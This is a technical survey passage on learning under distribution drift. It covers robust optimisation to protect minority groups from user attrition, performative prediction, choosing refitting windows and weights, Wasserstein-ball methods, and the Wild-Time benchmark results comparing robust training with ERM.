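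For k = 2, a ball that allows a variance of 1/p_min − 1 therefore contains every group with a share of at least p_min, and every mix of such groups. With p_min = 20%, the variance is 4, which is a radius of ρ = 2 in the earlier notation. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the loss of each of these groups, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues use a looser bound, (1/p_min − 1)², which gives 16 for the same p_min and is safe but more pessimistic than necessary.

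When users leave, no new pairs of input and label appear, whereas a rotation without label noise does create new pairs. Each remaining user's labels stay the same, and only the proportions change. P(y | x) for the whole population can still change if the groups label similar inputs differently, so this can be concept drift in the narrow sense. But the new distribution stays inside a ball whose size depends on the smallest group's share, which the developer may know.

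The limit is tightest when everyone in a group has the same loss, as in the two-group example. If losses vary a lot within groups, the worst-case distribution may consist of high-loss users from a group whose average loss is low.

### From one round to all rounds

The guarantee for one round lasts only if the minority's share stays above the floor. Suppose no group keeps more than a fraction ν_max of its users, and the minority's share of newcomers, s, is above p_min. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a minority whose share is above the floor in one round stays above it in the next if

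$$\nu(R_g) \;\ge\; 1 - (1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{s}{p_{\min}}.$$

The proof also needs a limit on the total number of users, which holds in every round if it holds at the start.

For example, suppose the floor is 20%, the minority makes up 30% of newcomers, and ν_max is 90%. Then at least 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 85% of minority users must stay. If retention is one minus the error rate, the minority's error rate can be up to 15%, even if every other group's is 10%.

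While the minority is above the floor, the ball contains its distribution, so the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the minority's loss. If that bound is low enough for the required retention, the minority is also above the floor in the next round, and the argument repeats with the same ball.

Robust training finds the lowest worst-case loss that the model class allows, but that loss may still be too high to meet the condition. The developer would also have to know the retention function to check the condition, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

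### Simulated classifiers

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on two clusters of two-dimensional points, where each cluster had its own linear labelling rule. One boundary works well for both clusters, but the best boundary for either cluster classifies only half of the other correctly. Each cluster started with 1,000 users, gained 1,000 each round, and lost users in proportion to its error rate.

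They refitted a logistic regression in every round, by ERM or by robust training with a floor of 20%, and repeated the experiment ten times. Under ERM, both groups began with similar, high accuracy, but after about 300 rounds the minority's accuracy fell rapidly in most runs. Under robust training, the minority's accuracy stayed at about 80%. In a separate test with a minority of only 1%, well below the floor, the robust model still classified 75% of the minority correctly.

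These are accuracies, so smaller weights can't explain the gain as they could in the rotating simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues also fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. Without that constraint, a useless all-zero model would have been optimal, because its logistic loss is only 0.69 on every example, below the 0.95 threshold they used in the dual formula during training.

They also simulated three groups at the corners of a triangle, with a model that estimates a central point. Under ERM, the only stable outcomes were the corners, where one group dominates. Under robust training, the only stable outcome was three equal groups.

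### Retyping tweets with autocomplete

The user study concerned word suggestions for tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues used 366,361 tweets to train simple language models that predict each word from the one before. They trained ten models, one for each combination of the two training methods and five shares of African-American English (10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%).

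Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard with suggestions from one of the models. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The study collected 1,000 responses, with 50 workers for each model and dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues interpolated between the five shares and put the resulting retention rates into their equations.

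Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight decrease for the majority. The difference in simulated user numbers was larger, because retention compounds from round to round.

The workers' responses are real, but the departures are hypothetical because nobody left the service. The workers typed tweets that the researchers had assigned, regardless of their own dialect. Their comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Satisfaction therefore didn't depend on the training loss alone, although the theory assumes that loss determines who stays.

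### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data, for example by causing users to leave. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which someone optimises a model and deploys it, and the distribution shifts in response. A "distribution map" assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its deployment produces, so that refitting on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

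*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) builds on a proof by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) that repeated ERM converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model's parameters θ. The condition is ε < μ/β, where ε is how far the data move (in Wasserstein distance) per unit of change in θ, μ is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ, and β is how fast the gradient in θ can change as an example moves.

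For example, suppose the average outcome after deploying a prediction θ is 10 + εθ, and the loss is squared error. Both μ and β are 2, so ε must be below 1 for refitting to converge. With ε = 0.5, refitting gives 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, converging to 20. With ε = 1.2, it gives 10, 22, 36.4 and grows without limit.

A penalty on θ can stop this growth, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows this for a more general version of the example. Adding θ² to the loss makes refitting converge to 12.5, even with ε = 1.2. But deploying 12.5 produces an average outcome of 25, so refitting may converge to a model that predicts badly.

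In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify settings where robust training amounts to a penalty on squared weights, and prove that repeated robust training converges under certain conditions. They criticise Peet-Pare and colleagues for proving convergence from unrealistic assumptions about the worst-case distributions.

The experiments of Peet-Pare and colleagues are still informative about the accuracy lost through robust training. Their simulated population had an 80% majority and a 20% minority, no single linear boundary could classify both groups well, and people changed their features to get a better decision. After 30 rounds at ε = 0.5, repeated ERM correctly classified 89.8% of the majority and 54.0% of the minority. Repeated robust training correctly classified 73.8% and 66.0%, and its overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 83.8%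 for ERM.

At those accuracies, the robust model would be more accurate overall only if the minority grew to more than 57% of the population. Nobody left in this simulation, so serving the minority better had no effect on the later mix of users.

### Wasserstein balls for applicants who adapt

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, study people who stay but adapt to the model. In their credit-scoring simulation, applicants change three features, such as the number of open credit lines, from x to x − εθ, while their true default status stays the same. A profile that used to be safe may now belong to a riskier applicant who has adjusted it, so the true boundary in terms of the reported features has moved.

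A Wasserstein ball suits this drift because it lets examples move. The learner collects new data after each deployment and centres the next ball on them, so the ball has to cover only the further change in behaviour. That change is ε times the change in θ and shrinks to zero as refitting converges.

Wang and colleagues penalise the squared distance each example moves, with weight λ, instead of fixing a radius. A larger weight corresponds to a smaller ball. In each round, the algorithm finds the position for each example that maximises the loss minus this penalty, then minimises the average loss over those positions. The weight may depend on the model.

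The proof of convergence assumes that:

- the data respond to the model with sensitivity at most ε,
- the loss is strongly convex in θ and has smooth gradients,
- the price varies smoothly with θ and stays within bounds,
- the price is high enough to give each example a single worst position.

If the price is constant, the distance to the stable model shrinks in each round by at least the factor

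$$\kappa = \frac{L\,(2\lambda\varepsilon + L)}{m\,\mu},$$

provided that κ is below 1. Here m is the curvature of the loss in θ, L limits how fast the loss's gradients change between examples and between models, and μ measures how sharply the objective falls away from an example's worst position. As λ grows, μ approaches 2λ and κ approaches εL/m, which gives the condition for ordinary refitting again. For a logistic loss, a larger ball makes the condition stricter, so the robust method has a guarantee for a smaller range of responses than ERM.

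If the algorithm finds the worst positions only approximately, it converges to a neighbourhood of the stable model. The stable model can differ from the performative optimum, and Wang and colleagues give a bound on the distance between them that is proportional to ε.

They compared their method with ERM and with robust training over a Kullback–Leibler ball, for ε from 0 to 80. They trained on perturbed records and measured accuracy on test applicants before and after the applicants adapted. ERM was more accurate after deployment when ε = 0, but both robust methods were more accurate than ERM once applicants responded at every positive ε tested. They show the differences only in plots. All the simulated applicants followed the same formula, so the result may not hold for people who respond in different ways or misread the model.

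### What the protection depends on

The floor on the minority's share is hard to choose. A ball for groups of at least 20% can give a 10% group at most 70% of the worst-case weight, so the guarantee no longer covers it. A lower floor makes training more pessimistic and requires more data. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, also find the radius hard to set in advance. In one simulation, they used a small extra sample with group labels to choose the amount of robustness, so that the minority's loss was at most about 25% above the majority's. This method needs some of the group labels that robust training was supposed to make unnecessary. The robust model narrowed the gap between the groups but had a higher overall loss.

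Mislabelled examples can look like a badly served minority. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the ball for a 20% floor can give those examples up to 70% of the worst-case weight, and the larger radius that Hashimoto and colleagues use can give them all of it. Trimming, the remedy tried on the court records, could also remove a small minority that the model serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method can be both robust to bad data and fair to unknown groups.

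The spiral also occurs only when the model can't predict well for both groups at once. Hardt proves that if the model can be any function of the input, changing how often each kind of input appears doesn't change the best model, as long as every kind still appears. A recogniser that could infer the accent from the recording could therefore fit both accents, given unlimited data. With limited data, a shrinking group can still get worse predictions because few examples of it remain.

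Hashimoto and colleagues also assume that average loss drives people away. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove that, under suitable starting conditions, a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing share if its retention falls whenever its share does. Repeated loss minimisation can produce this pattern even under common fairness rules. They conclude that a fairness rule must equalise whatever makes users leave. Loan applicants, for example, may leave because the lender rejects them, and equal losses would then not keep the groups in balance. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

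The retention model keeps each group's distribution fixed, but in practice outside drift continues as users come and go. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses data that come partly from people's response to the model and partly from an outside source that changes over time. If the outside source always supplies at least a fraction *a* of the data, repeated ERM tolerates a stronger response, as long as ε < μ/((1 − *a*)β). But the stable model now moves too, and the paper's upper bound on the excess loss from refitting grows with the total distance it moves.

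## Refitting on recent data

Refitting a model on recent data is the main alternative to robust training for handling drift. A refitted model faces only the drift since its examples were collected, rather than all the drift since a fixed robust model was trained. However, it learns from fewer examples, because older ones follow an outdated rule.

### How long a window to keep

Suppose examples arrive one at a time, and a developer regularly refits a model by ERM on the last r of them. For any candidate model, the average loss on this window can differ from today's expected loss for two reasons. One is sampling error, which shrinks like c/√r, where the constant c is larger for more flexible models. The other is drift error, because the examples come from older distributions. If the expected loss of every candidate changes by at most Δ from one example to the next, the drift error is at most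 about Δr. The total is then at most

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{r}} + \Delta r.$$

The slope of this expression in r is −c/(2r^{3/2}) + Δ, which is zero at

$$r = \left(\frac{c}{2\Delta}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At the best window size, the sampling error is exactly twice the drift error. With c = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the best window is about 63 examples.

| Window r | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
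| 10 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.030 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 125 | 0.089 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.03 |

A window of 10 is too noisy, and a window of 1,000 gives a total above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The choice matters less between these extremes. Halving or doubling the best window raises the total by only about 13%, and the guess at Δ would have to be wrong by a factor of 2.8 to change the window that much.

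The total limits the gap between window loss and current loss for every candidate at once. The fitted model can therefore be worse than the best candidate by up to twice the total, because its window loss may be too low by that amount and the best candidate's too high by the same amount. However, Δr is pessimistic under steady drift, because the average example in the window is only half as old as the oldest. Replacing Δr with Δr/2 changes the best window size to 100 examples and lowers the total to 0.15.

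For classifiers, c is proportional to the square root of the VC dimension ν, the largest number of points that the class of models can label in every possible way. For linear boundaries through the origin, ν is the number of features. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises earlier work showing that the best window has length of order (ν/Δ²)^{1/3} and gives an excess error of order (νΔ)^{1/3}. No method that knows only the limit Δ can improve on this order in general. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long and the error halves.

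For example, suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month, the true boundary turns by one degree a month, and 10% of labels are flipped as in the rotating simulation. After a month, the old and new rules disagree on one applicant in 180. Each disagreement changes the expected error by 0.8, so Δ is about 0.000044 per loan. With c = 1, the best window is about 500 loans, or five months. The average loan in that window is 2.5 months old, so the refitted boundary stays about 2.5° behind the true one for as long as the drift continues.

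This assumes that labels arrive immediately. If the newest labelled loan is τ steps old, the drift error becomes Δ(r + τ). The extra Δτ does not depend on r, so the best window length stays the same and no window removes the extra error. With a two-year wait for labels, even a boundary that perfectly fits the newest labelled loans would be 24° from the current one.

### A drifting rule without label noise

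Less data is enough when the labels follow the rule exactly. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) study this case in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*. They assume that the inputs always come from the same distribution, the rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, and the rules at consecutive steps disagree on at most a share Δ of inputs. This is the setting of the rotating simulation without flipped labels.

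Without label noise, the current rule makes no mistakes on its own examples, so it takes few examples to rule out a wrong candidate. Sampling error then shrinks like d/r instead of √(d/r), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Minimising the sum d/r + Δr gives a window of √(d/Δ) examples and a total of 2√(dΔ). For d = 1 and Δ = 0.001, the window is 32 examples and the total is 0.06, compared with 63 examples and 0.19 in the noisy case.

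In the early 1990s, David Helmbold and Philip Long obtained an error of order √(dΔ), up to a logarithmic factor that Long later removed. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a smaller order for linear boundaries. But their best methods had no guarantee of a practical running time. Methods with such a guarantee had larger errors, of order d√Δ for one by Helmbold and Long and (dΔ)^{1/4} for one by Crammer and colleagues, again ignoring logarithms. With d = 100 features and Δ = 10⁻⁶, both formulas give 0.1, while √(dΔ) is 0.01.

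Hanneke and colleagues reach √(dΔ), up to a logarithmic factor, with an efficient algorithm for linear boundaries through the origin, provided that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The normally distributed inputs of the rotating simulation qualify, since only an input's direction determines its side of the boundary. The algorithm works on one batch of examples at a time:

1. Find a rough boundary with a variant of the perceptron, an old method that changes the weights only after a mistake.
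2. Keep the examples close to this boundary and fit a new one to them with a hinge loss, searching only near the current weights.
3. Repeat with a narrower band and a smaller search region. Each round halves the error, until it is of order √(dΔ).
4. Use the result to make predictions while the next batch arrives, then start again.

After the rough start, only examples near the boundary need labels. The share that need one also falls roughly like √(dΔ), which helps if labels must come from paid experts.

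These algorithms require Δ as an input. For general classes, Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that does not. It uses the longest window for which a single rule makes only a few mistakes on every recent stretch. Without label noise, more mistakes would indicate drift. The method's error is close to that of the best window chosen with knowledge of the drift, even when the speed of drift varies.

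Refitting can't drive the error to zero while the boundary keeps moving. Hanneke and colleagues prove, for linear boundaries in two dimensions, that a learner can guarantee that its average rate of mistakes tends to zero only if the average drift per step does too. In the proof, coin tosses that no learner can predict determine how the boundary turns.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

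When 10% of labels are flipped, mistakes no longer indicate drift, because even the correct rule disagrees with the flipped labels. A developer also can't measure the drift directly, because there is only one example from each distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal solve this by assessing whether a longer window would help, instead of estimating the size of the drift.

Their algorithm starts with the latest example and compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. Doubling the window reduces the sampling error by about 29%. It increases the drift error by no more than the discrepancy between the two windows, which is the largest difference in average loss that any candidate model shows between them. If the discrepancy is small, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats. If the discrepancy is more than four times an upper limit on the sampling error, chance is an unlikely explanation, so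 the algorithm stops and keeps r.

For classifiers, ordinary ERM can compute the discrepancy. One flips the labels in the newer half of the longer window, leaves the older half alone, and finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the result. If the rule hasn't changed, a classifier that fits one half well fits the other badly, and its two error rates add up to about 1. If the rule has completely reversed, one classifier can fit both halves. The discrepancy is

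$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,(\text{error rate on the older half} + \text{error rate on the flipped newer half}).$$

Without label noise, it is 0 if the rule did not change, 0.083 if the boundary turned by 30° between the two halves, and 0.5 if the rule reversed completely.

Let D(P, Q) be the largest difference in expected error that any classifier in the class shows between distributions P and Q, and let P_T be the current distribution. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier fitted on the chosen window has an error that exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

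$$\min_{r \le T}\left[\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + \max_{t<r} D(P_T, P_{T-t}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\,\right].$$

The first two terms are the sampling error and the drift error, and the third is a small extra error from not knowing the drift. Apart from the constant, the algorithm does almost as well as a developer who knew the best window. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a lower bound of the same order as the first two terms.

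The drift term depends on how far past distributions are from the current one, not on the total movement between them. In one example, the rule changes back and forth on two tiny intervals. It moves by Δ at every step, but no past rule is more than Δ from the current one. A developer who plans for steady drift of Δ uses a short window and gets a guarantee of order Δ^{1/3}, whereas the adaptive algorithm can use the whole record and gets a guarantee close to Δ. With Δ = 0.001, these are 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Seasonal changes could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

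The constants make the algorithm hard to use as stated. With c = 1, a 5% chance of failure and the usual constant for losses between 0 and 1, the stopping threshold is still 0.575 at 1,024 examples, but the discrepancy can never exceed 0.5. The algorithm would therefore keep at least 2,048 examples, given a long enough record, even if the rule had reversed the day before. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.001, the best window was 63 examples. A developer could keep the comparison of nested windows and choose a lower threshold by testing it on past data, but the formal guarantee would no longer hold.

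Part of the slack comes from using a bound on sampling error that covers the worst-case distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces it with a bound computed from the data when estimating how often each of several categories occurs. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products, but almost all its sales come from 100 of them. For the last 10,000 sales, the older bound on the sampling error is about 1 and the newer one about 0.1. The new algorithm compares each window with the shorter ones it has kept, and also works when the shop adds or drops products. Mazzetto expects the proof strategy to extend to other learning problems, which would make adaptive windows more practical for classifiers.

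### Weights that fade with age

A window gives an example full weight until it drops out. The common alternative is to let weights decay with age, usually by a fixed percentage per period (exponential decay). Anderson and Keehan (2025), in *Nonstationary Distribution Estimation via Wasserstein Probability Flows*, point out that exponential decay gives the best forecast in a general case where a level moves by independent random steps and each observation adds independent noise.

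An alternative to down-weighting old observations at a fixed decay rate is to estimate the whole sequence of past distributions. This method chooses distributions that make the observations likely, with a penalty of λ times the total Wasserstein distance between consecutive distributions. All observations get equal weight when λ is infinite, and the latest gets all the weight when λ is zero. For values in between, the estimate also depends on how far apart the observations are, whereas a fixed decay rate does not.

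*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights for ERM from a model of random change. The model divides all possible pairs (x, y) into m small bins that are equally likely under a fixed parent distribution. In period t, it multiplies the probability of each bin by a random factor W^t with mean 1, independently of the other bins. A factor of 1.2 makes the pairs in that bin about 20% more common than under the parent distribution. Like an f-divergence ball, the model reweights pairs and can change P(y | x), but its weights are random rather than worst-case.

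The developer minimises a weighted sum of the average losses in the last K periods, with weight β_k on the period k steps back. If every period has n examples, the expected excess loss in the next period T + 1 is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(W^{T+1} - \sum_{k=1}^K \beta_k W^{T+1-k}\Big)^2\Big] + \frac{m}{n}\sum_{k=1}^K \beta_k^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the weighted past predicts the next period's factors, and the second is sampling error. Equal weights are best if sampling error dominates, but if the shifts dominate, choosing the weights becomes a forecasting problem and the best choice depends on how the factors change over time. For example, if each factor depends only on its value in the previous period plus fresh noise, and that dependence is strong, most of the weight goes to the latest period.

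Exponential weights emerge when part of each shift lasts and part of it disappears at once. The corresponding time-series model, ARMA(1,1), has two parameters: φ sets how long shifts persist, and θ, smaller than φ, reduces the influence of the latest surprise. The best forecast of the next factor is then

$$\text{next forecast} = \text{constant} + (\varphi - \theta)\times\text{latest value} + \theta\times\text{previous forecast}.$$

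The previous forecast contains the value before that, multiplied by θ, so the weights on past periods are (φ − θ), (φ − θ)θ, (φ − θ)θ² and so on. With φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, the first four weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and over a long history the weights add up to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over all periods, because the factors tend to return to their mean.

That even share suits changes that come and go, but not a boundary that keeps turning in one direction. Jeong and colleagues assume that predictable trends have already been removed and model only the remaining random changes. When the boundary rotates steadily, old data become less and less useful, and giving the distant past any fixed share does harm.

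In practice, developers choose the weights in one of two ways. They can use cross-validation to pick a mixture of equal weights, exponential weights and extra weight on the latest period. Or they can pick some summary statistics, such as the average of each feature, and find the weights with which past values of those statistics best predicted later ones.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, networks trained on school yearbook portraits from before 1970 predicted gender in later portraits. Retraining the final layers with the new weights raised average accuracy for 10 of 11 training methods, for instance from 80.9% to 84.0% for ERM. For a network trained robustly over groups, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. These changes are measured against the original networks, so some of the gain may come from retraining the final layers rather than from the new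 weights.

For stocks, they predicted the next day's volatility of 15 market indices, refitting a linear model every week from 2006 to 2012. Their estimated weights gave a lower squared error than equal weights or a ten-week window, but about the same error as ordinary exponential weights. The estimated weights also looked exponential on average, so a developer could have used the simpler method with about the same error.

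The third problem shows that the newest data aren't always the most relevant. The task was to predict the duration of New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from the three previous Decembers. To choose the weights, Jeong and colleagues compared travel speeds in November 2022 with those in earlier Novembers, for the same times of day and pick-up places. The year 2020 mostly got no weight, and 2019 got slightly more than 2021, probably because of the pandemic. These weights gave a lower squared error than equal weights or the latest December alone. They also did better than weights based only on trip distances, which don't reflect changes in how long the same trip takes. All 100 runs predicted the same month, though, so we can't tell from them how often comparing speeds would help.

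### A Wasserstein ball around weighted data

Weighted ERM still treats the weighted sample as if it were the next distribution. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, allow for error by minimising the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around the weighted sample.

They describe the drift by a profile θ₁, θ₂, …, where θᵢ limits the Wasserstein distance between the next period's distribution and the one i periods before it. In the linear case, θᵢ = ρi, so the distribution can move by up to ρ each period. The method balances two quantities that depend on the weights wᵢ:

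$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad D_p = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

N_eff is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give roughly the same sampling error. D_p is the weighted drift, and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance, which averages the p-th power of the distances that examples move. For bounded data and a large enough radius ε, the chance that the next distribution lies outside the ball is at most

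$$\exp\!\big(-C\,N_{\text{eff}}\,(\varepsilon - D_p)^{2p}\big)$$

for some constant C. The drift uses up part of the radius, and only the rest is left to absorb sampling error.

Keehan and colleagues prove that the best weights, which maximise the exponent, have the form a₁ − a₂θᵢᵖ, cut off at zero. For p = 1 and linear drift, the weights are triangular, falling linearly to zero at age ε/ρ. For example, if the radius is five times the drift per period, the last four observations get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and older ones get none. The effective sample size is then 3.3, and the weighted drift is 2ρ, which leaves 3ρ of the radius for sampling error. For p = 2, the weights fall slowly at first and then faster.

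They also derive the best window and the best exponential decay for p = 1. When ε/ρ is large, the best window is two thirds as long as the triangle. The following table compares the schemes, each optimally tuned, under linear drift and a long history. An exponent at 89% of the best is equivalent to losing 11% of the effective sample.

| Weights | Exponent, p = 1 | Exponent, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 100% |
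| Triangular | 100% | 99% |
| Window | 89% | 93% |
| Exponential | 89% | 76% |

A well-chosen window therefore loses little. Exponential weighting loses more at p = 2 because it never fully discards the oldest observations, and squaring the distances makes them count heavily.

When the drift is moderate, the radius needed for a given confidence grows like ρ^{1/3}, and the length of history worth keeping shrinks like ρ^{−2/3}. These are the same powers as in the window calculation for a noisy classifier. With very fast drift, it is best to keep only the latest observation. With very slow drift, the number of dimensions matters. For p = 1 and ten-dimensional data, reducing the drift a thousandfold shrinks the guaranteed radius by a factor of only about 1.6. Keehan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise choosing the radius by cross-validation.

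An older approach puts a ball around each observation, with a larger radius for older observations, and guards against the distributions that lie in all the balls. Since each ball is centred on a single observation, its radius can't shrink as data accumulate. Even without drift, the intersection need not converge to the true distribution.

### The newsvendor experiment

Keehan and colleagues tested the method on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. In their simulation, each of 1,000 consumers buys one unit of one item or nothing. An unsold unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs between 3 and 9, depending on the item. The market is usually in its normal state, but in 1% to 10% of periods it is in an unusual one with different purchase probabilities. In both states, each item's purchase probability changes by a random amount of at most δ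 every period.

The seller has 100 periods of past demand. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that would have given the lowest total cost over the last 30 of these periods, then placed one order for the next period. They repeated this 3,000 times and compared four methods:

- equal weights and no ball,
- exponential weights and no ball,
- optimal weights with a ball of order 2,
- the intersection of separate balls.

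With a single item and very little drift, equal weights had the lowest cost. The weighted ball could have reproduced them, but the tuning didn't always pick the right settings, so it did slightly worse. Equal weights performed poorly with faster drift, and the weighted ball was best from moderate drift onwards. With ten items, it cost about 11% less than exponential weights at δ = 0.05 and about 15% less at δ = 0.1. Triangular weights did about as well as the optimal ones. Part of the growth with the number of items comes from the design, since each item's probability moves separately, so more items mean more total movement.

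The differences from equal weights appear only in plots. The experiment had no windowed baseline, so the evidence on windows is only theoretical. In the theoretical analysis, a window was closer to the optimal weights than exponential decay was for this type of ball.

### What the robust margin adds

The weighted ball differs from exponential weights in both the shape of the weights and the margin, so the gain of 11% to 15% could come from either or both. The margin probably accounts for much of it, since switching between triangular and optimal weights made little difference, but confirming this would require a test with the same weights and no ball.

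For one item, we can work out what the margin does. Let u be the cost of a unit of unmet demand and o the cost of an unsold unit. Without a ball, the best order is the weighted quantile of past demand at level u/(u + o). With a ball of order 2, and ignoring limits on demand, it is

$$\text{weighted quantile} + \varepsilon\,\frac{u - o}{2\sqrt{uo}}.$$

For u = 4 and o = 1, the seller orders the weighted 80th percentile plus 0.75ε. This margin is a safety stock that protects against the more expensive mistake and disappears when both mistakes cost the same. If all past demands are equal, the order matches the one Scarf derived for a demand with that common value as its mean and a standard deviation of ε. With several items, a single radius sets all the safety stocks, each in proportion to that item's u − o.

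A safety stock makes sense under drift, because next period's demand is more uncertain than the past data suggest. But a seller could add one to exponential weights without any robust optimisation and tune it on the same 30 periods. Only the robust method had this extra setting in the experiment, so the results don't show that the worst-case calculation itself is necessary.

A ball of order 1 would have been almost useless here. It adds nearly the same amount to the worst-case cost of every order quantity, so the best quantity hardly changes.

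When only the inputs move, training a linear classifier with hinge loss robustly over a ball of order 1 again amounts to adding a penalty on the size of θ, this time to weighted ERM. The margin has no preferred direction, because the researcher doesn't know which way the boundary will turn next. It can still help by reducing overfitting, which matters more after refitting because the effective sample is small.

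Refitting also reduces the drift that the margin has to cover. With a five-month window, the lender's model is 2.5° behind the true boundary. In the calculation with unlimited data, the robust model with k = 4 had a lower mean hinge loss than ERM only once the drift reached about 20°. If labels take two years to arrive, the lender's model is about 26.5° behind, so the k = 4 model would have the lower hinge loss, but it would make the same mistakes as ERM.

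## Photographs, hospital admissions and news headlines over the years

Researchers can study real change over time by training a model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this with 13 training methods on six tasks, and several later studies have reused their data. One of the methods is robust training over groups, so the benchmark compares it directly with ERM.

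### Six tasks split by date

| Task | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Gender, from a portrait of an American high-school student | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 |
| Satellite images | Which of 62 kinds of land use an image shows | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Readmission | Whether a hospital patient returns within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| Mortality | Whether a patient dies in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
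| HuffPost | Which of 11 news categories a headline belongs to | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| arXiv | Which of 172 subjects a research paper belongs to, from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

Yao and colleagues measured accuracy on every task except mortality, where they used AUC because few patients die. They reported the average score over the test periods and the score in the worst period. They measured in-distribution performance on examples held back from the training years.

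ERM did worse on the later years in all six tasks. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 79.5% on Yearbook, from 73.0% to 61.3% on readmission and from 53.8% to 45.9% on arXiv. These drops are larger than a typical split would give, because Yao and colleagues tried several split dates for each task and kept the one where ERM's performance fell the most. If anything, this choice of split disadvantages ERM relative to the other methods.

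The benchmark doesn't isolate concept drift. The mix of labels changes over time in every dataset, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate covariate shift from concept drift. To check whether the later examples are simply harder, they trained ERM on data from all years and tested it on the same later examples. Accuracy rose to 94.6% on Yearbook and 78.1% on HuffPost, close to the in-distribution figures. On readmission it fell to 57.2%, which suggests that the later patients are harder to predict whatever the training data. The check also favours the drift explanation, because the test set appears to include later examples used to retrain the models. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures that separate how well a model adapts over time from how difficult the data are, and tests them on Yearbook and the satellite images.

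### Time windows as groups

Robust training over groups requires a group label for each example, but a stream of dated records has no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a window of L periods along the training years and treated the data in each window as a group. Robust training then minimises the loss on the window where it is highest. For example, six years of data and a three-year window give four overlapping groups: years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. Yao and colleagues used five-year windows for Yearbook and two-year windows for HuffPost.

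The ambiguity set contains a future year only if that year resembles some mixture of past windows, so it would cover the return of an old hairstyle but not the arrival of a new one. The worst window is the one the model fits worst, which may well be the oldest. The latest year is probably the best guide to the next, but it belongs to only one window, while a year in the middle can belong to L of them. If the rule keeps moving in one direction, robust training can therefore put most of its weight on the period least like the future.

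### Robust training against ERM

The table gives scores in percent, with AUC on the same scale.

| Task | ERM, training years | Robust, training years | ERM, later years | Robust, later years | ERM, worst period | Robust, worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 96.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 46.6 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 36.6 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 53.1 |
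| Mortality (AUC) | 90.9 | 89.2 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 49.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 37.2 |

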